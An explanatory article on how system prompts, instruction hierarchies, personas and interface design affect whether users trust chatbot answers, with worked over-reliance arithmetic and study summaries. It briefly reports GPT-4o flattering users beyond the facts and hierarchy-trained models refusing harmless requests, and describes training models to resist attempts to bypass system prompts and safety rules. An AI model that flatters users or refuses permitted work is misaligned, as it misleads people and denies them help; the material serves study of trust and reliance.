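# How system prompts and interface design shape users' trust in language model answers

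## From hidden instructions to a user's judgement: the basic concepts

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions with a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. People use them to look up facts, summarise documents, write code and plan trips. Their answers are often right, but the wrong ones usually read just as well, so users have to decide how much to trust them, mostly without the means to check every line.

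That decision depends on the model, but also on the instructions that the company behind a chatbot places before the conversation and the way the screen presents the reply. The company can change both without retraining the model. Psychologists, communication scholars and researchers in human-computer interaction have run experiments on both. Some of these experiments test only whether a design raises trust. It matters more whether the design leads people to believe right answers more and wrong answers less, because a design that raises trust in every answer does harm whenever the answer is wrong.

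### From the keyboard to the screen

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the model usually receives more than that text, which is called the user prompt. It first receives the system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes system prompts as guidelines that last through the conversation and take precedence over the user's requests. They can come from the developer that trained the model or from a deployer, the company or person who builds a product on it. A bank, for instance, might write rules for the assistant on its website, in addition to any the developer has set. Developers train models to resolve conflicts between instructions using an order of priority called the instruction hierarchy. Most providers keep their system prompts confidential and tell the model not to reveal them.

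Software then joins everything into a single text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who work with open models, gives an example. The system prompt tells the model, Zephyr-7B, to be a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. A template joins the two messages, marks where each begins, and adds a last marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that last marker, some models may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The model receives the combined text as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and continues it. Its reply follows the pirate instruction by addressing the user as "Matey" and answers the question by explaining that humans cannot eat helicopters.

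What the model generates is not quite what the reader sees, either. In the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, the output runs in separate channels: one for the model's reasoning, one mostly for calls to outside tools, and one, labelled "final", for the answer to the user. OpenAI tells programmers to keep the reasoning off the screen, because it did not train that text to the same safety standard. There is another reason in OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*: the reasoning could give away rules in the deployer's instructions. (OpenAI's terms differ a little from the usual ones. It puts the instructions in a "developer message" and keeps "system message" for settings such as the current date.)

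After that, the interface formats the text with headings, lists and links, puts a name and perhaps a face beside it, shows it all at once or word by word, and may add a warning underneath. The user then reads the answer and decides whether to use it, check it or discard it.

### Why the user cannot tell which layer is responsible

Anyone can guess that the pirate accent came from an instruction, but most instructions leave no such trace. If an answer is short and has no caveats, the model may have learned to write that way in training, the developer or the deployer may have asked for brevity, or the interface may have hidden a paragraph of caveats behind a button. All of these look the same on the screen. Neumann and colleagues point out that users may attribute behaviour to the model when it comes from a system prompt, and so form wrong ideas of what the model can do. The behaviour can also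 change when the prompt is edited. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, edited the system prompt of its "Ask Grok" function several times within one week of July 2025.

Even the company that runs a product can have trouble finding out why its answers got worse. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for six weeks that its quality had dropped, though they described very different symptoms. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), three unrelated changes to the product caused the problem, while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, did not change. One change added a line to the system prompt to make the model less wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Later tests showed a 3 percent loss of quality,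 according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and that neither its staff's use nor its tests reproduced the problem at first.

OpenAI had a similar puzzle a year earlier, when ChatGPT began to flatter its users and agree with them well beyond what the facts supported, which researchers call sycophancy. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) recorded that an OpenAI employee first blamed the system message. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described a GPT-4o update that the company had started to roll back. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists remedies for both training and system prompts, so both probably contributed.

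An experiment that compares two chatbots as sold compares their training, instructions and interfaces together, as they were on a particular date. To learn what one of these elements does, the researcher has to change it and keep the others the same.

### Trust and reliance

Psychologists and engineers worried about misplaced trust in machines long before there were language models. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, begins with examples of too much or too little trust. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after a navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators trusted automated controllers too little, so they rejected them and lost their benefits.

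Lee and See treat reliance as behaviour and trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Beliefs about a machine influence trust, trust influences the intention to use the machine, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to engage it or the effort outweighs the gain. With a chatbot, trust is the user's belief that an answer or the system is accurate and dependable, and reliance is what the user does with the answer, such as adopting, sharing or checking it.

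More trust is therefore good only if the answers deserve it. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They also describe its resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a user gives every answer an 80% chance of being right, the user's trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but the user cannot tell which answers to doubt.

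Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. Both are easiest to handle as rates. If an assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a user accepts 78 of the right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, the over-reliance rate is 75% (15 of 20) and the under-reliance rate is 2.5% (2 of 80).

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 78 | 2 | 80 |
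| Wrong answers | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, here 15 / 20 = 75%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right answers that the user rejects, here 2 / 80 = 2.5%. A study that recorded only agreement would report 93 acceptances out of 100, which doesn't show how well the user tells right answers from wrong ones. A decision is correct when the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. This user's judgement adds very little, because it leads to 83 correct decisions, and accepting everything unread would lead to 80.

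In the same invented example, switching to a more confident-looking screen leads the user to accept all 80 right answers and 19 of the wrong ones. Under-reliance falls to zero, trust ratings probably go up, and over-reliance rises to 95%. A stern warning instead cuts acceptance to 60 right answers and 11 wrong ones. Over-reliance drops to 55%, but under-reliance rises to 25% and only 69 decisions are correct. A good design would lead the user to accept something like 77 right answers and 8 wrong ones, which gives 3.75% under-reliance, 40% over-reliance and 89 correct decisions.

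An over-reliance rate does not show how much damage the errors do. If the assistant gets 98 questions in 100 right, a rate of 75% means one or two accepted errors per hundred questions rather than 15, so more accurate models reduce the problem even if readers' behaviour stays the same. Definitions of over-reliance also vary. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, count any acceptance of an incorrect recommendation, but they also cite a stricter definition that counts only cases where the person could have chosen better alone. If the user in the example could have answered only six of those 15 questions correctly unaided, the strict rate is 6 / 20, or 30%.

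### Why readers go by surface cues

People ask a chatbot questions because they don't know the answers, and checking every reply would use up much of the time the chatbot saves. So when they accept three wrong answers in four, carelessness is often not the reason, or not the only one. Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance on a machine when fully understanding it is impractical. Readers therefore fall back on whatever signs they have, including how easy the text is to read.

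*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) is the classic demonstration that people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read, though it did not involve language models. In the experiment, 229 undergraduates judged 32 statements about well-known and obscure cities, such as "Osorno is in Chile", printed in different colours on a white background. Blue and red were highly visible, while green, yellow and light blue were moderately visible. The students judged the moderately visible statements true at chance level and the highly visible ones true significantly more often than that, although colour had no bearing on whether the statements were true. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with roughly 0.5 for repeating a statement.

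The experience behind this is processing fluency, the felt ease with which a person takes something in. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) traces it to repetition, familiar structure and features of the text such as contrast, coherence and rhyme. In one experiment the paper describes, readers found aphorisms more convincing when they rhymed. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) adds readable handwriting and print, clear sound and a familiar accent. People seem unable to tell these sources of ease apart.

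Reber and Unkelbach argue from Bayes' theorem that if most of the statements a person has met are true, fluency is a reliable cue to truth, in the sense that it beats guessing. People also learn to link fluency with truth. In an experiment by Unkelbach, people trained on material in which the easy-to-read statements were false later judged hard-to-read statements true more often than easy ones.

The same theorem shows where the cue fails. Write T for "the answer is true" and E for "the answer reads easily":

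P(T | E) = P(E | T) P(T) / [P(E | T) P(T) + P(E | not T) P(not T)]

If true answers (T) and false answers are equally likely to be easy to read (E), then P(E | T) = P(E | not T), and Bayes' rule gives P(T | E) = P(T). If an assistant is right 80% of the time, an answer that is easy to read is therefore still 80% likely to be right. Language models may come close to this case, since their errors are often fluent and plausible.

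Readers also see understanding in text that was produced without any. The standard example is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he intended it as a platform for research into human-machine conversation, not as a chatbot. As Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966), the program scanned a sentence for a keyword, cut the sentence up around it and fitted a piece into a stock frame, so that "It seems that you hate me" could come back as "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it could return a remark with no content. The main scripts imitated a psychotherapist because patients assume that a psychiatrist's questions have a purpose. A patient who mentions a boat ride and is asked to talk about boats does not conclude that the psychiatrist has never heard of them. Weizenbaum called the knowledge and insight that users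 found in ELIZA "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

Some ELIZA users were hard to convince that they were not typing to a human. Weizenbaum reported a sample dialogue and observations but no measurements, so we know that this can happen but not how often. Two details of the set-up resemble modern systems. The script was data, separate from the program, so a writer could give ELIZA a different role without changing the program's code. ELIZA also worked best when someone first told the user to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist.

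The word "machine" also leads users to make assumptions about an answer before they read it. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described a "machine heuristic" in 2008. His original wording, quoted in Waddell (2025), *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic*, was about news: if a machine chose the story, it must be "objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". *Machine heuristic* (2024) turned the idea into a seven-item questionnaire scale, based on three surveys of 1,129 people in total. The surveys' labels for machines were expert, efficient and fair, but also rigid, superfluous and complex. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* accordingly distinguishes a positive form of the heuristic, that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, from a negative form, that they cannot make nuanced subjective judgements.

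Both forms can operate in the same experiment. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, found with 291 US adults that trust in fact-checkers depended on how strongly the interface triggered each form. Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, found with 480 participants that AI fact-checking evoked the machine heuristic more strongly than human fact-checking did, yet people judged its quality to be lower. People therefore do not always rate work more highly because a machine produced it. The heuristic also applies equally to a chatbot's right and wrong answers, so it can raise or lower trust but cannot by itself improve the resolution of that trust, meaning how well it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

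### How studies measure trust and reliance

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it. For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) had 115 students at the University of Edinburgh rate their trust on a scale from 1 to 5. Frequent users averaged 3.43 and infrequent users 2.85. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT somewhat less than the others, at 3.06 against 3.35. Trust was among the lowest for generating citations, but confidence in ChatGPT's referencing was the strongest correlate of overall trust. Bouyzourn and Birch take this as a sign of automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output. That seems to go further than the data allow, because the correlation shows only that students who trusted ChatGPT's referencing more also tended to trust it more overall. The ratings did not record whether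 anyone accepted or rejected an answer. Bouyzourn and Birch also define trust as "calibrated reliance", although Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance.

Liu and colleagues measured over-reliance by inserting plausible errors into the replies of a chatbot built on GPT-4 and checking how much of the misinformation got into participants' final work. The 77 participants used the chatbot to solve quizzes, summarise an article and plan a trip. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, copying, pasting and pauses of three seconds, and a questionnaire at the end asked about trust. Frequent copying and pasting was associated with high over-reliance, as was not reading the task carefully at the start. Some participants hesitated, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted the error anyway, so counting follow-up questions as checking would have wrongly classed them as careful.

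Liu and colleagues set the time limits so that participants would need the chatbot, told them to use it, and warned that they might cut the pay of those who did not engage seriously. The results may partly reflect haste and obedience, and the rates could well be lower among people who are free to stop using the chatbot.

Clicks on sources and time spent are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A click may mean that the user doubts the answer, or only that the topic interests them. A user who does not click may be gullible or may already know the answer. A long pause may reflect scrutiny, confusion or an interruption. Agreement is also ambiguous, because a person who agrees with a right answer might have given it unaided. Some studies therefore compare results with and without the assistant.

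The measures can disagree without any of them being faulty. Lee and See list workload, lack of time, effort and people's confidence in their own ability among the factors that come between trust and action. A nurse may trust an assistant and still check every dose because a mistake would be grave. She would rate her trust as high, but the logs would show low reliance. A student with ten minutes left may paste in an answer that he only half believes. If a new design raises only the ratings, it has changed users' attitudes. Finding out whether it has helped them requires separate counts of the right and wrong answers they accept.

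## How a system prompt steers what the model says

A language model has no separate control for tone, length or caution. The deployer's instructions are part of the text that the model continues, and they work because they are there when it writes. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, express the reply in round t of a conversation as

r_t = f_θ(p, h_{t−1}, u_t)

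where p is the system prompt, h_{t−1} is everything the user and the model have written so far, u_t is the user's latest message, and θ stands for the weights that training produced. Editing the prompt changes p and leaves θ alone, so a deployer can only draw on abilities and habits that the weights already hold.

The formula does not rank the system prompt p above the user's message u_t. The chat template marks who wrote each part, but the model has to learn which part to follow when two conflict. Suppose a deployer writes "Answer only in English" and a user writes "Answer in French". Without training for such cases, the model has no rule for choosing between them.

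### How models learn to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that models often gave a deployer's system messages the same priority as text from users and third parties. This had become dangerous because models were starting to read web pages and emails, where anyone could plant an instruction. The researchers proposed a rule that system messages should take precedence over user messages, and user messages over third-party content.

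Wallace and colleagues separated instructions that fit the higher-ranking ones from instructions that don't, because a model that ignored everyone below the deployer would be useless. If the system prompt makes the model a car salesman, a user's request to speak Spanish fits, and the model should comply. A request to become a gardening helper or a question about the Navier-Stokes equation doesn't fit. The model should ignore such instructions where it can, and refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

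The researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo this behaviour with two kinds of artificial examples. For instructions that fit with higher-level ones, a language model wrote a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into pieces. The researchers placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if the whole request were in the system message. For conflicting instructions, they generated system prompts with a rule, such as never giving legal advice, and user messages that tried to get around it. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had never seen the user's attempt, or to refuse.

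The trained model was 63% better at keeping its system prompt confidential and over 30% better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety training, although the training examples had not included such attempts. It also ignored or refused some harmless requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, so these figures matter less now than the method, which teaches a model to give the system prompt priority. Models can learn this well or badly, and a later test of eight models, described below, found very large differences.

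### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI has since turned the idea into a longer set of ranks, the chain of command. It appears in the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses "developer" for a customer who builds a product on OpenAI's models, in other words a deployer. The ranks in that version, from October 2025, are these:

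| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a system message | OpenAI only |
| Developer | The deployer, plus a few defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; the deployer can replace the defaults |
| User | The user, plus defaults in the Spec | OpenAI and the deployer; the user can replace the defaults |
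| Guideline | The Spec | The deployer or the user, even by implication |
| No authority | Earlier replies, tool results, quoted text | Not applicable: the model should not treat these as instructions unless a higher level tells it to |

Guidelines are easier to override than user-level defaults. Avoiding swear words is a guideline, so a user can override it implicitly by asking for a realistic pirate. Overriding a user-level default takes an explicit instruction. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one applies. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* also gives the example of a user who asks the model to "roast" them. That request overrides a low-level policy against abuse, but no request can override the hard limits that apply to helping someone make a bomb.

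Suppose the maker of a homework app instructs the model to give hints and never full solutions. A pupil who asks for the full solution should get a hint, because the maker's instructions take priority over the pupil's. If the maker's instructions don't mention solutions, the pupil should get the full solution.

OpenAI gives deployers this latitude partly because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose customers. That argument works best for restrictions that users notice. In the same document, OpenAI concedes that users may not know a deployer's messages exist and may want different things from the deployer. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI commits to a stricter standard, under which customisation should not override anything above guideline level except to comply with local law. It encourages deployers to do the same but does not require it.

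OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". Most rules are still defaults that users and deployers can change (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

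According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI is retiring most of its detailed rules on style, and the model is to adapt to what people prefer. Deployers' own instructions about tone and format may matter more as a result. Objectivity remains a stronger default. A deployer or user can explicitly ask the model to argue from one perspective, but the model should not do so merely because it guesses the user wants to hear it. Mowshowitz objected that the deletions went beyond style, since they included whole sections on curiosity and on loving humanity.

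### What deployers write

To find out what system prompts contain, Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 of them in July 2025. Only 32 came from official sources: Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft's templates for its Azure cloud service, and code from the US Veterans Administration. The rest came from popular collections on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some of these came from open-source projects, and others were texts that people had extracted from commercial products.

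The researchers first read 41 prompts line by line, choosing official ones and others whose wording they could verify. They labelled each distinct kind of instruction, which gave 51 codes, and grouped the codes into seven themes. These themes then guided LLooM, a tool that uses language models to find recurring ideas in text. It proposed 240 concepts from the full collection, and the researchers sorted those into seven revised topics:

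| Topic | What the instructions cover |
|---|---|
| Role and identity | Who the AI is, such as a writing tutor or a customer service agent |
| Capabilities and domain | What it can do and which special knowledge it has |
| Communication style and structure | Tone, organisation of the reply, adapting to different users |
| Compliance, safety and security | Harmful content, legal limits, protection of users |
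| Deployment and operation | Available tools, the current time, the technical setting |
| Values and principles | Objectivity, privacy, cultural considerations |
| Response quality | Thoroughness, relevance, reliable information |

Of the 1,309 prompts, 1,107 served a single purpose, such as teaching German to beginners or designing logos for health apps. The other 202 were for general products such as ChatGPT and for adaptable tools such as coding assistants. Both kinds covered all seven topics, mostly at similar rates. Role and identity made up over 40% of segments in the single-purpose prompts and over 25% in the general ones. Instructions about deployment and operation appeared in over 40% of general prompts and a little over 20% of single-purpose ones. The general prompts were also far longer, averaging about 10,400 characters compared with about 2,800 for the single-purpose prompts,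 as calculated from the lengths that Neumann and colleagues list for each source.

These percentages are rough. A language model did the scoring, and the amount of text on a topic is a poor guide to its importance, since "be harmless" is only two words. All 1,107 single-purpose prompts came from one GitHub collection of custom chatbots, so they may not resemble what a bank or a hospital writes. The list of topics is probably more reliable than the percentages, because the close reading and the automated analysis produced similar lists, although the close reading guided the automated analysis.

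Instructions about quality and instructions about style affect readers' trust differently. "Check the figures before answering" is meant to make more answers right, while "Sound friendly and confident" changes how answers sound, whether or not they are right. Many prompts contain both kinds of instruction.

The instructions also belong to the product, not the model. Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains that the prompt in its own Claude apps supplies information such as the current date and encourages habits such as formatting code in a standard way. Updates to this prompt do not apply to the API that other companies use to access the same models. Someone who likes Claude's manner in Anthropic's app may therefore find it different in another company's product.

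### Edits to Claude's instructions

Changes between versions of a system prompt show what a company wants to correct. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the instructions for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Outsiders extracted these prompts from the product and posted them on GitHub, so the wording may contain errors or gaps. The comparison does not measure how the answers changed.

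The older prompt included lengthy instructions discouraging bullet points. It told Claude to write even reports and technical documents in prose, without lists or much bold type, unless the user asked for them. The newer one allows lists when the user requests them or when the content has enough parts that a list makes it clearer. It rules out formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats, explaining that formatting makes a conversation sound more formal and professional. Both versions forbid bullet points when Claude declines a request, because prose softens the refusal.

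Breunig partly blames the old rule for a fault in Fable 5's writing. He thinks the model still wrote lists, but packed their short, curt points into dense paragraphs. This is one reader's impression, but it is plausible, because an instruction can remove bullet marks more easily than it can change how a model organises its material. The reason given in the new prompt concerns how an answer feels to the reader. If formatting makes text sound professional, it may also make the text seem more reliable, even when it is wrong.

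A second edit tells Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The prompt explains that Claude is honest by default, and that such words sound disingenuous when used to persuade. Removing "honestly" deprives the reader of no useful information, since the word can precede a false statement as easily as a true one. Breunig sees the rule as a quick fix for a habit that Anthropic either could not train out of Fable 5.1 or noticed too late. Looking at earlier Claude models, he found that such rules come and go, as training often makes an instruction unnecessary and the habit sometimes returns in a later model.

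Anthropic also deleted a passage stating that Claude does not want to foster over-reliance on itself or encourage continued engagement. The passage told Claude never to thank people merely for reaching out and never to ask them to keep talking. It appeared among the rules on users' wellbeing, where "over-reliance" means leaning on Claude for company and support rather than accepting its wrong answers. Breunig guesses that the rule may have ended conversations too abruptly or reduced use of the product. His account of earlier models suggests a third explanation, that training had made the passage redundant. The text of a prompt cannot settle which explanation is right, and the deletion does not prove that Claude now encourages dependence.

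One less noticeable edit may directly affect accuracy. The old prompt recommended one search or other tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. Under the new prompt, the model should make as many calls as it needs to answer well and no more. If Claude now searches too little for some questions, it will have less evidence for its answers, which may read just as smoothly.

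### One question under three system prompts

In an invented example, a user writes that a jar of honey has gone hard and cloudy and asks whether it is still safe to eat. The three system prompts below differ only in their instructions on tone, hedging and format.

The first is "Be warm. Sound sure of yourself. Write in sentences." The model might answer:

> Good news, your honey is safe to eat! The sugar has only crystallised, and standing the jar in warm water will turn it liquid again.

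The second is "Be formal. Express uncertainty. Write in sentences." The answer becomes:

> The honey is probably safe to eat. Its sugar has most likely crystallised, although I cannot examine the jar. Standing the jar in warm water should make the honey liquid again.

The third is "Be neutral. Do not hedge. Use a list."

> The honey is safe to eat. Its sugar has crystallised, and standing the jar in warm water will turn it liquid.

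All three answers make the same claims about safety, cause and remedy, so if the honey has spoiled, all three are wrong. The model's evidence is no better for the first answer than for the second, so a reader who would act on the first but not the second is responding to a difference that the instructions produced.

The second answer hedges because the deployer told the model to hedge on every question. The hedge may be the honest choice for this question, but if "probably" appears as often with right answers as with wrong ones, it does not help anyone decide which answers to check. A general instruction about tone does not prevent that.

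In real prompts, instructions about style usually affect substance too. The word limits that Anthropic set for Claude Code in 2026 were meant to cut wordiness, but they also lowered quality somewhat.

### How reliably models follow their instructions

Models follow simple instructions well when no other instruction contradicts them. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight open models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions about matters such as language, format and tone. One instruction might ask for plain prose and the other for JSON, a data format for programs. A simple program checked each reply. Given only one instruction from a pair, every model complied at least 94% of the time. When one instruction was in the system prompt and the other came from the user, the models followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of cases.

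A model may side with the system prompt for reasons unrelated to its rank, for instance because it prefers whichever instruction comes first. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore also put both instructions in the user's message, and calculated

effect of rank = (rate of following the system prompt in a conflict) − (rate of following the same instruction when it comes first in the user's message)

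Placing an instruction in the system prompt rather than the user's message raised compliance by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B but lowered it by 29 and 26 points in the two Llama models. It made almost no difference in Gemma-3-27B (+2 points). This may well be because that model's chat template has no separate place for a system prompt and pastes the text into the user's turn.

Llama-3.1-8B, the model at 10%, had information about the conflict in its internal activity but did not normally act on it in the deployer's favour. The researchers could predict with 97% accuracy which side the model would follow by using its activity just before it began to write, compared with 80% using only the type of conflict and the wording. They raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts by adding a calculated pattern to that activity.

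None of these eight models runs ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 short conversations to test whether OpenAI's own models comply with the whole Model Spec, including the chain of command. In one, a deployer has set up a "HaikuBot" that may only reply with a single haiku, and the right response is one haiku even though the user asks for three to choose from.

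| Model | Compliance with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models do better, partly because OpenAI changed the Spec after training the older ones. The test also covers honesty, safety and style, so the 87% does not measure obedience to deployers alone. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such cases occur. The prompts were everyday requests without tricks, and the scores would probably be lower for users who try to get around a rule.

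GPT-5 Thinking did the grading in that test. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that models acting as judges often preferred a reply that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. On one set of such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. Guo and Wolfe reduced the risk of such errors by giving the grader a short rule for each case and checking the rules against human judgements. Balp-Straffon and colleagues avoided it by grading with programs, so they could test only what a program can check. Neither test measures how well a model follows an instruction such as "be balanced", which matters more to users than whether it answers in prose or JSON.

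### Long conversations and trained habits

The system prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows, so it becomes a smaller share of the text. A single-purpose prompt of average length is perhaps 700 tokens, which would be less than 1% of the longest conversation that Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran with the model Gemma 3 27B, at 75,000 tokens. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives a small example in which an opening instruction told the model to begin every reply with the letter r. The model did so in the first turn but not in the fourth or the tenth, when thousands of tokens of its own replies came after the instruction. A version that kept the instruction separate and supplied it again also missed it in the fourth turn, but followed it in the tenth.

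Models' adherence to instructions can weaken as a conversation gets longer, but the loss now looks small in conversations of ordinary length. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) set a lasting rule at the start, added turns that did not mention it, and tested whether recent models still followed it. On average, they followed it 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. DeepSeek-v4-Flash barely declined, while Gemini-3.1-Pro lost 10 points by the end. Models broke rules about exact form more often than rules about meaning.

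The decline is clearer in longer conversations. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested conversations of 50 turns and found that accuracy fell substantially even when the model had only one rule to follow. The best model, a version of Gemini, lost up to 12% in three of the test's settings. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level whenever the rules were reset, which suggests that the models could still follow rules late in a conversation but followed them less reliably as the rules got older.

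Luz de Araujo and colleagues went further, testing seven models from 2025 in conversations of more than 100 rounds. They used the system prompt to assign characters such as the computer HAL 9000 and measured how well each model stayed in character. Fidelity declined steadily, and it declined more when the user brought practical tasks, such as planning a trip, than when the user interviewed the character. Every conversation fitted well within the amount of text the models can process, so a lack of room does not explain the decline. As fidelity declined, each model's replies became more like those it gave with no character assigned.

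Few people will see the full effect, because the test conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. Still, an AI tutor told to ask questions and withhold answers could start giving answers late in a long session, and the pupil would have no warning that the instructions had weakened. OpenAI also states that ChatGPT drops part of the history when a conversation no longer fits in the model's context window, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still access.

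As a model drifts from its system prompt, it falls back on habits it learned in training, some of which show even at the start. Anthropic needed a written rule against "honestly" because the word kept coming back, and Fable 5 kept making curt, list-like points even when told not to use lists. OpenAI edited the system prompt to curb GPT-4o's flattery in 2025, but it also withdrew the model update that had caused much of it. A deployer can ask for caution in a sentence and will usually get cautious wording in the first few replies, but whether that caution lasts and appears in the answers that need it depends much more on how the developer trained the model.

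## Personas, warmth and agreement

Many system prompts begin by giving the model a job, such as "You are an experienced tax adviser". Others ask it to be friendly, or lead it to take the user's side. Like the word limits that lowered Claude Code's quality, these instructions can change how often a model is right, but users' trust does not reliably rise or fall with its accuracy.

### Expert personas

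*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) found that no role given to a language model significantly improved its accuracy, and some roles reduced it. The study tested nine open models on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. Of the 162 roles, 112 were occupations and most of the others were relationships, such as mother or friend. Roles from the question's own field did only slightly better than other roles. A larger benefit would have been a reasonable hope, because models learn from text by experts and by people who are confused about a subject, and naming an expert might steer them towards the experts' text.

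Accuracy did rise significantly when the researchers picked the best role for each question after seeing the results. But at least one of 162 attempts at a multiple-choice question is likely to be right by luck. When they tried to pick the best role in advance, they often did no better than choosing at random.

Those models are old, and later results are more mixed. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly calculated a 35 in 36 chance of rolling a total of at least three with two dice. When given a mathematical persona, it counted nine ways of rolling less than three, although there is only one.

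The personas did improve some open-ended replies. On a test in which a language model marks each reply out of ten, they raised scores by 0.65 points for extracting information from a text and 0.60 for science questions, but lowered coding scores by 0.65. Hu and colleagues think that the science persona added no knowledge and only gave the answer a structure that the marking model scores more highly. Human readers may be just as easily swayed by structure.

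The effect also depends on the task. According to *The Persona Paradox* (2026), the personas of an emergency doctor and an emergency nurse improved models' performance on emergency cases, but medical personas often made performance worse in primary care, lowering accuracy by about 10 percentage points. In *Principled Personas* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues found that expert personas mostly helped or did no harm. Irrelevant details such as colours or names, which deployers often give their assistants, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models.

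Test scores may also fail to measure what people want from an expert. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 Wharton School report whose title says that expert personas don't improve factual accuracy, and ask what else a persona changes. They took real requests in which users had assigned the model a role, wrote a version of each without the role, and gave both versions to eight models. Both versions contained the same checkable rules, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. The table shows how the role changed the scores of five of the models, in percentage points.

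| Model | Depth of expertise | Following explicit rules | Avoiding unsupported specifics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | −30.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +19.3 | −28.9 | −0.7 |

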